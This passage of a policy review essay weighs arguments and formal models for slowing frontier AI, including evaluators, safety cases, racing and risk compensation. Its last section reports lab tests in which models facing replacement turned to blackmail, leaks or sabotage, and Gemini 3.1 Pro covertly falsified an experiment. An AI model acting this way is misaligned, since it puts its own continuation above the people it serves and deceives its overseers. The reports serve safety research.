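In the blackmail case, training on similar scenarios improved the score without fixing the broader fault. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell whether training fixed the fault or only prepared the model for similar tests, but someone who can read the training data often can. For this reason, Amodei calls for embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents. He considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

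Tests before release also miss what companies do with models they don't release. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that an internal model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as one on sale.

Anthropic's decision to let evaluators in voluntarily may not remove the need for a law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks voluntary access will fail. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to admit those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that evaluators who earned a fifth of that while working among its staff would eventually apply for one. He predicts something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen,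 before Enron collapsed. Even if his prediction about careers proves wrong, a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and it is most likely to do so when they have found something serious.

Legal access also has limits, because evaluators must be able to interpret what they see. Under one popular proposal, a company would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that its model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt until it had addressed their concerns. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under great pressure to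 let development continue. Companies might then continue dangerous development with official approval. Westover also worries that auditors could favour some companies over others or hold models back for too long.

Some of Westover's doubts would remain even if auditors could tell exactly which releases would cause harm. Thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer had decided not to release, or the methods for building it. Companies might also release fewer models and run fewer tests that could reveal bad behaviour, leaving the public with a false sense of security.

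Amodei used to give a similar reason for keeping AI laws modest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, which would reveal the risks as they emerged. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for compulsory tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. This is more convincing for some areas than for others, because it is much easier to find out whether a model can break into a computer system than to show that it would never choose to.

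Westover prefers cruder rules, at least for now. These might bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or cap the computing power they spend on that research. An inspector can check a date or a computing budget without deciding whether a model is trustworthy. But such rules hold back safe models as much as dangerous ones.

### Safety work takes time

Suppose safety researchers need nine months to understand each generation of models, and companies finish a new generation every six months. The researchers fall three months further behind with each generation, so after four they are a year behind. More money might speed up the research. If it can't do so enough, the only other solution is for companies to take longer over each generation. Carlsmith makes a similar argument for capability restraint. He strongly supports automated alignment research, because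 human researchers are scarce and slow, but he thinks AIs doing the research will need time too.

In September 2026 Amodei said he had been persuaded to call for a slowdown by the attack by OpenAI's agents and by the drastically faster progress of AI since about the summer. He said this speedup came mainly from AI systems helping to build their successors, and he fears that the process could become too fast for people to understand and control the results.

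Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more alarmed. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thinks that better ways of scoring a model's work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

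There is less agreement on how much time would be enough. Amodei believes another year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, AI Futures Project, 2026). He does not expect anyone to know within a year or two how to align a superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with help from AI systems.

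The main counterargument is that waiting also has risks. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. A safe superintelligence might greatly reduce both. He calculates that even if it eliminated them, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower figure is for someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term survival, and the higher is for someone who cares mostly about people alive today. He thinks research could easily cut the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

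On this reasoning, the case for waiting depends on how quickly the risk is falling. A 5% risk that falls by a point a year gives a reason to keep waiting, but a 20% risk that research cannot reduce does not. Carlsmith therefore criticises people who would continue a pause until they had something like a proof of safety. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, goes further and argues that nobody will ever know that alignment is solved, because people will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. This is a good objection to a pause that lasts until alignment is solved, since such a pause would never end. Carlsmith would avoid the problem by setting a standard for each new level of capability, and changing it if the restraint was failing and unapproved projects were catching up.

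### Time is worth buying only if researchers can use it

Supporters of research first treat progress on present-day problems as a reason not to slow down. Amodei takes it as a reason to slow down now, although he thinks the models of 2023 were too limited to make a pause worthwhile. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In rough terms:

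value of a delay = length of the delay × (risk removed per month − cost of waiting per month).

If research removes no risk, delaying AI has only drawbacks. The more risk research removes each month, the more useful an extra month is. Evidence that alignment is tractable therefore strengthens the case for delay as well as the case for funding research.

But an extra year would gain nothing if researchers would solve the problem before dangerous models arrived anyway. Garriga-Alonso thinks something like this is true, since he expects present tools to be enough. The case for delay is strongest if alignment is solvable but not in the time available, which is roughly what Amodei and Hubinger believe.

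Another objection is that slowing AI might be more useful later. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected reasons that people in AI safety gave for not trying to slow AI. One was that safety work is most productive just before someone builds the dangerous system, so developers should get as close as they can and then stop. Decker thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, partly because no AI could survive such a catastrophe without far more robots to keep things running. He compares a pause now to OpenAI's 2019 decision to initially withhold GPT-2 for fear of misuse, which looks silly in hindsight.

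Westover replies that a driver heading for a cliff should brake before reaching the edge, because the brakes may not work as well as expected. A company that slows down now also shows others that it is serious, whereas a promise to stop later is hard to believe. These are good reasons to start slowing down before research reaches its most productive stage. Still, Decker sees no realistic danger of extinction for three years, while Christiano sees roughly a 10% chance of an AI takeover within one year. Anyone sure that Decker is right should save the delay for later.

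Some people doubt that researchers could use the time for alignment at all. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, would use it to make people more intelligent so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade, which is longer than he thinks any restraint is likely to last. He thinks it is a mistake to give up technical alignment work and campaign only for a ban.

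### What the supporters propose

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with government help where the law makes it hard for competitors to cooperate. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

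In November he turned these ideas into five principles for legislation, which Stanton sets out:

1. *Risk assessment.* A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even an internal training run, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
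3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* A company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's companion article.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the last of these, Parekh explains, Amodei had considered either capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that reach a certain level of capability without matching safety and security. He now prefers the second option, because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh thinks that this option, together with the power to block training, comes close to a licence to train. The option also raises Westover's problem again, since an agency would have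 to judge whether a model's safety matched its capability.

Amodei still rejects a pause. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects AI to bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Christiano thinks AI companies should pause improvements to their algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capabilities, until they can protect those methods and their models' weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. In his view, better security now would let companies slow down later. A company might see its models going wrong and want to stop, but it would no longer have a real option to do so if China had already stolen the technology.

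| Proposal | What it restricts | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | Using a much stronger model to build its successors | After a fixed wait, perhaps 60–90 days |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training or releasing models above a threshold | When safety and security catch up |
| Christiano's pause | Improving algorithms | When companies can protect their models and methods |
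| Westover's time lag | Using new models for AI research | When each model is six months old |
| MIRI's treaty | Development towards superintelligence | When developers can continue safely |

OpenAI's leaders also want to slow down, but they say less about who would enforce a slowdown. Pachocki, quoted by Sloan, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they gave government no role and proposed no enforcement.

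### Rivals may catch up

Decker thinks a slowdown could make AI companies less careful. Monitoring a model during training and delaying it when something looks wrong both cost money. A company can afford these precautions only if it has a lead over its competitors and some market power. If the leading companies paused, others would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

This argument is strong against one company pausing alone, but weaker against a law that binds every company in a country, because the law would also slow the leader's competitors. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a company gives up its head start to spend more time on safety. The company gains only as much time as it was ahead, and Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

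A national law does not bind foreign rivals. By the same estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Amodei wants to protect that lead by blocking exports of advanced chips to China and stopping Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants better security and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Westover thinks the lead is larger than it looks, because a lot of Chinese progress follows American progress. If so, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat.

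None of this would provide the many years Lifland wants, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Carlsmith is less confident of a deal, though he argues that if both countries understood the danger, each might want to go slowly as long as the other did.

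A pause would get harder to enforce every year. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but they can't easily detect a small team improving its algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments, although AI systems might speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

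### Who would hold the power

A national regulator can approve AI models without controlling them, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Carlsmith therefore worries less about national regulation than about international control, where there is no obvious neutral regulator. An American company's safety case might contain its most valuable secrets. If some of the inspectors were Chinese, the American government would assume that those secrets would leak and help any illegal project China was running.

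One way to avoid this is for countries to share their technology in a single international project. Another is for one country to become powerful enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either would give a few people enormous power, and the surveillance needed to find every secret research team would give them more. Carlsmith considers this concentration of power one of the biggest dangers of slowing AI. He adds that unrestrained development could also concentrate power in a company or a government.

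Rules can also protect companies already ahead. A large company can afford lawyers and testing staff, while a newcomer may not be able to. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused him of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit one's own company. Sacks would rely on product liability instead. Parekh notes that Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small firms but not a company about to join the leaders.

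Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion about Amodei's motives but draws the opposite conclusion. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly by making its competitors adopt testing it already does. Karpf wants the government to decide on the rules without letting the industry shape them. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. A rule could reduce harm even if its author profits from it, so the risk of industry capture is more a reason to be careful about who writes the law than a reason to have none.

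### Governments may waste the time

Barak doubts that governments would use a pause well. His doubt matters a great deal for preparations that only governments can make, such as new laws and international agreements, but less for alignment research, which company researchers could continue during a pause whatever Congress did. Still, a badly designed slowdown could restrict the research it was supposed to help, or provoke a backlash that made later safety laws harder to pass.

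Grace thinks people hold slowdowns to an unfair standard. Researchers willing to attempt something as ambitious as aligning a superintelligence dismissed slowing AI because it would be hard to coordinate. They also tended to assume that a rule was worthless unless it could stop every dangerous project, when it might still stop or delay many of them.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position, but is more sympathetic to "pacing", or adjusting the speed of development as risks change. He complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, which lets supporters promise too much and opponents attack things that nobody has proposed. He still expects governments to try it soon, as capabilities grow and incidents continue, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has designed a workable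 one by then.

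## Formal models of research, speed and regulation

Whether research and extra time help each other or replace each other depends on how hard the problem is. A small formula shows how. It is an illustration, not an estimate:

P = 1 − exp(−k·r·T)

P is the chance that researchers solve a problem in time, k is tractability, r is research effort and T is the time available. The formula assumes that researchers are equally likely to find the solution in any month they work, and that solutions come twice as fast with twice the effort. Take a hard problem and an easy one, each with a year to go:

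| | Hard problem (k·r = 0.3 a year) | Easy problem (k·r = 2 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 26% | 86% |
| Double the effort or the time | 45% | 98% |
| Double both | 70% | Nearly 100% |

On the hard problem, doubling the effort adds 19 percentage points if the deadline stays the same and 25 if researchers also get a second year, so money and time each make the other more useful. On the easy problem, a second year adds less than 2 points once the effort has doubled, so money and time largely substitute for each other.

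The switch comes where the cross-derivative, which measures how much extra effort raises the value of extra time, changes sign:

∂²P/∂r∂T = k·exp(−k·r·T)·(1 − k·r·T)

This is positive when k·r·T is below 1 and negative when it is above 1. At 1, P is 63%. So as long as researchers have less than a 63% chance of finishing in time, a small addition of research makes extra time more useful, and vice versa.

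Progress on present-day problems is evidence that k is high, but a higher k can make delay either more or less useful. A second year adds 9 percentage points if k·r is 0.1, 25 if it is 0.7, and 12 if it is 2. Doubling the research effort adds the same amounts, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either more funding or more time.

Any such reason has to come from what the formula omits. Research costs money, and delay has drawbacks, including that a rival may use it to catch up. Ten teams can't always do in one year what one team does in ten. Some problems appear only in more capable AI systems, so nobody can start on them early. Nobody knows k, either. Suppose k·r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2. The chance of success is then 48%, and doubling the effort raises it to 58%. Putting the average, 1.05, into the formula gives 65% and 88% instead, because the average hides the possibility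 that the problem is very hard.

### How long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the AI risk that research removes against the deaths during the wait. He counts only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only options were launching superintelligence now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

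The choice is more often about when to launch. A simplified version of Bostrom's calculation shows how the answer depends on research. Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that one person in 40 dies each year. Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly fall in AI risk no longer makes up for the yearly deaths:

- If research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is a little under two years.
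- If it removes 20% a year, the best wait is about seven years.
- If it removes 2% a year, it is best not to wait at all.

The fuller versions of Bostrom's model have the same pattern. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Progress at intermediate rates favours the longest delays, though even these are usually under ten years.

Bostrom's advice depends heavily on counting only living people. Someone who cared mainly about humanity's survival would replace the yearly deaths with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, for which Carlsmith's 0.1% is a reasonable stand-in. In the same calculation, the best wait at 20% a year rises from seven years to 21. At 2% a year it rises from nothing to more than a century, so two people who agree about how well research works can still disagree by a hundred years about how long to delay. Bostrom wrote in the discussion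 of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that his standpoint is the correct one.

Like some of the people whose reasons Grace collected, Bostrom would save a pause for late in development, after the dangerous system is built but before it is widely released. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, then slow down once researchers have made the easier improvements. In many of his scenarios, he would hurry to build the system. This is a real argument against slowing down now, but it assumes that the danger begins at release and that the first developer to build the system is able to stop.

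### Danger before the launch

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates two kinds of danger, because a company can lose control of an AI system it hasn't launched. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up each month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. When development slows, researchers know more by the time each new capability arrives, but the world is also exposed to each system for longer. Delay reduces risk only if the extra knowledge lowers risk more than the longer exposure raises it.

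The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. In his example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. To stay under the cap, safety research has to make the final system 57 times less dangerous, which requires halving the danger almost six times. If a company uses all its computing power for safety research, each halving takes about three months, or 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the one-year delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator couldn't keep both promises under any policy.

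Gan's solution is to do the safety research first and then catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the wait, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The result depends on whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. Gan also treats rivals only as a deadline, so they never respond to what the company does.

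Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) comes closest to comparing research with a slowdown directly. A company can do more safety research without delaying any new capability if it takes the computing power from its customers. In Gan's model, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose about two months' worth of services. For the same loss of services, the best rule he tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one percentage point more, so at this modest sacrifice research alone achieves almost as much as research with a slowdown.

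The advice changes when safety requires a larger sacrifice. Each further cut to customers' computing power hurts them more, so slowing capabilities research eventually becomes the smaller sacrifice. The same is true if capabilities research already uses more than about 64% of the computing power. According to its accounts for 2026, one frontier company spent at least 73% of its computing budget on uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures a slowdown is the smaller sacrifice.

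### Learning about a technology before relying on it

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) conclude that when a technology's dangers become clear over time, businesses should adopt it slowly at first and faster later. The abstract of a later version adds that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason for slower adoption. A more powerful technology does more harm if it goes wrong, so learning about its dangers before adopting it is more valuable. Without regulation, companies adopt it inefficiently because other people bear some of the damage. The tentative remedy, as reported in Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, is a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

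This argument supports limiting where people use AI, such as in hospitals or courts, more than limiting how fast companies develop it. The argument also assumes that society learns while it waits. If people learn about AI mainly by using it, as Cowen believes, the advice can reverse. Gan cites a later model in which learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose trials as a compromise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator would choose between immediate release and a restricted test, then use the test results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They find that a tax on expected harm can't achieve the same result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

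### How much to spend

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this spending with the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

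In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion, about a thousand times the $266 million that Longview had directed to AI risk by June 2026. His figures are a strong argument that society should be willing to pay much more, but they depend on how much the spending reduces the risk. The field also has too few senior researchers to use $300 billion well next year.

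Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, instead models how much risk to accept. A planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer, and is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. Because the yearly risk is constant, safety research has no role in the model. An extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds economic growth from sources other than AI and the option of pausing to work on safety, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risk.

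### Races between developers

A single planner can stop whenever that is best, but competing companies may not be able to. The classic model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. Each of n teams has some ability at building AI and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for ability minus care finishes first. The winner's care, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI works safely. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are. If nobody knows how able any team is, the chance of disaster is

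1 − μ/(e·n)

or zero when μ is at least e·n. Here μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. With μ = 1 and full hostility (e = 1), two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk.

Safety research can be added to this formula. If research halved the amount by which care slows a team down, μ would double, and the risk with five teams would fall from 80% to 60%. Halving the hostility would have the same effect. Doing both would lower the risk to 20%, so either change reduces the risk by 20 percentage points on its own, but by 40 points if the other has already been made. In this model, safety research reduces risk more when the developers also cooperate.

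Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can increase risk. If two fully hostile teams know both teams' capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that know the race is close take fewer precautions. However, *Information in risky technology races* finds that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help at the early, uncertain stages of development, so the earlier result may not count against putting evaluators inside companies. The paper also cautions against relying too much on any one model, including its own.

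The teams in the 2013 model also choose once and never react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes past a certain level of risk. If each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race until disaster is certain. Better monitoring usually reduces the risk, but at moderate levels of trust it can increase the risk before it helps, because each company waits for the other to stop first.

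Companies race partly to win and partly because other people would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these causes. If racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the contest closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If the risk is 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap. These shares depend on which cause Gan removes first. Averaging both orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest at the higher risk and 44% at the lower. On these numbers, making companies liable for the harm would not by itself remove the contest, so a good part of the race would remain.

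*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of companies affects the way they divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies shift towards speed. With enough companies, all of them race even though each expects winning to leave it worse off. Giving every company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but can make that AI more or less dangerous depending on the number of competitors. A subsidy that companies can spend as they like is therefore a risky way to fund safety.

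Competition can also lead companies to delay releasing AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies sometimes release AI too early in order to be first, and sometimes wait too long so that a rival will do the experimenting.

All these results assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) instead put pairs of volunteers in a simple race, where they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but it built up a risk to themselves of as much as 10%, 60% or 90%. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, not only a taste for risk, helped explain the unsafe choices. How volunteers play a game is weak evidence of how company boards behave, but the result fits what AI company employees say about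 competitive pressure.

### When a rule helps

*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which careful developers pay an extra cost and move at speed 1. Careless developers move at a higher speed s, but may lose everything. When the finish is close, the case for regulation depends on the size of that risk, p. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives the limits:

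- *Below 1 − 1/s*, speed is worth the risk even for the developers as a group, so a safety rule does more harm than good.
- *Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)*, all the developers would be better off being careful, but the careless ones win. A rule helps here.
- *Above 1 − 1/(3s)*, carelessness is so dangerous that developers avoid it without a rule.

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, a rule helps when their risk of losing everything is between 33% and 78%. At the lower limit, the extra speed exactly offsets the risk, so (1 − p)·s = 1, where p is the risk and s is the relative speed. The upper limit is much higher because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival instead of sharing it, as two equally fast developers would.

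These limits would be a poor guide to a catastrophe, because in this model only the careless developer suffers. If the public also suffered, a rule would be worthwhile at far lower risks.

A poorly targeted rule can also make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can lower safety, because the general developer may then leave the safety work to the specialist. This result supports regulating frontier developers directly, but not any particular limit on the speed of AI development.

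### Safer AI may invite bigger risks

Suppose a company accepts a 2% chance of a serious accident in order to keep up with its rivals. Researchers then find a method that halves the danger of any given system. The company could keep its present system and run a 1% risk, or release a more powerful one and run a 2% risk again. Economists call the second response risk compensation, and some have looked for it in drivers of safer cars. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that it may be stronger in AI because competition pushes companies to turn extra safety into extra performance. A breakthrough that everyone adopts could therefore leave AI as dangerous as before.

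Companies can't respond to a safety improvement by building more capable systems if they already build the most capable ones they can, whatever the risk. Every safety improvement then reduces the danger, so small fixes are most reliable when companies care least about safety. If companies are holding back a more powerful system because it is unsafe, they may release it after a small fix, and only a large improvement is sure to help. Modeling Cooperation thinks it very unlikely that a fix would leave total risk higher than before, since that requires restrictive assumptions.

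The effect of safety work also depends on when it is done. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that if a company has already decided what to build and how careful to be, any safety work outsiders then add is pure gain. If the outsiders go first, the company may do less safety work itself or build something more dangerous. Amodei's preferred rule, which would block more capable models until safety catches up, would write a form of risk compensation into law, because each advance in safety would permit an advance in capabilities. The public would then gain from the research mainly by getting powerful AI sooner at the permitted level of risk.

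Spreading safety methods widely could have a similar drawback. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish people who want to live longer would accept more risk from AI than is rational for humanity, so a method that makes the risk look acceptable to them might increase the danger. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* suggests that preventing small, visible accidents may also do slight harm if those accidents would have made people take larger dangers seriously. Such warnings can matter, as the attack by OpenAI's agents helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. Still, it would be hard to justify leaving a known fault in place as a warning, and the essay also describes strong controls as very important once AI is capable of a takeover.

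Safety research can also have the opposite effect and make a slowdown easier to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to advance AI capabilities while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. In the model, there is no danger as long as capabilities stay behind safety knowledge. The faster safety knowledge advances, the easier it is for the companies to slow to its pace together without a law. But even when it advances almost as fast as the companies can race, a race remains possible if the risk is low enough. Hiding internal capabilities makes cooperation harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Evaluators inside the companies would help by making such a lead harder to hide.

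Which effect dominates depends on how companies would respond to a fix. The formal models assume a response, so they can't settle the matter.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

| Input | How it changes the advice | What evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of safety research | Delay is worth most at middling values if only living people count | Test scores before and after fixes, but no measure of catastrophe avoided |
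| Risk at full speed | A higher risk favours more research and usually a longer delay | Expert judgement |
| Cost of waiting | A higher cost shortens the best delay | Good data on deaths, while the weight of future people is a moral question |
| Speed lost by being careful | A larger loss makes racing more tempting | No general measurement |
| Division of computing power | A large research share makes slowing development cheaper | One company's accounts |
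| Response to safer AI | Strong risk compensation weakens the case for research alone | Theory, with little evidence from AI companies |

The productivity of safety research affects the results of almost every model that includes it, but Gan writes that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. He derived his own figure by fitting the judgements of the AI Futures Project. The study in which Claude researched ten failures measured what a known amount of work achieved, but only in test scores.

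## Laboratory tests on misbehaving models

In a laboratory, researchers can give a model the same task before and after a fix and count how often it misbehaves. These counts are the most direct measure so far of what safety research achieves. The clearest results concern blackmail, covert rule-breaking, cheating and flattery, all of which can occur without an attacker.

### Blackmail

In the best-known version of the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that the engineer is having an affair. Anthropic ran scenarios of this kind on 16 models in 2025. In a summary quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reports that models from every developer turned to blackmail, leaks or similar conduct in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The 96% rate for Claude Opus 4 therefore applies to a situation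 where the model had no other way to do so, and it gives little idea how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

To find out what would remove the behaviour, Anthropic's researchers experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They had finished pretraining both models before the company published the scenario, so neither model could have read about the test. They averaged three tests, which gave Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic reports these results for different kinds of added training (a token is a word or part of a word):

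| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the model discussing its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of these discussions | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

About 10,000 examples of good behaviour made little difference, even though the scenarios closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. The advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, is the best evidence of a fix that generalises because it looked least like the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written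 principles.

In another experiment, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports the idea that the model was acting out stories about treacherous machines. The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and on new stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The gains from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning. The study in which Claude researched ten failures did not include that check.

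Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that this kind of misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September. Anthropic achieved this by training Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to the test. In situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, released on 24 November. Anthropic therefore took about four months to suppress the misbehaviour in situations close to the test and six to make a broader improvement. Six months is quick, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 before that improvement arrived.

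In a later, different test, Lynch and colleagues ran 12 newer models 20 times each in the scenario where Gemini 3.1 Pro falsified an experiment it had objected to. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of its runs, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 did so in one. The other ten models, five of them versions of Claude, never did so in a combined 200 runs. Several models from other companies did as well as Claude without Anthropic's training, so the test doesn't show that this training explains Claude's record.

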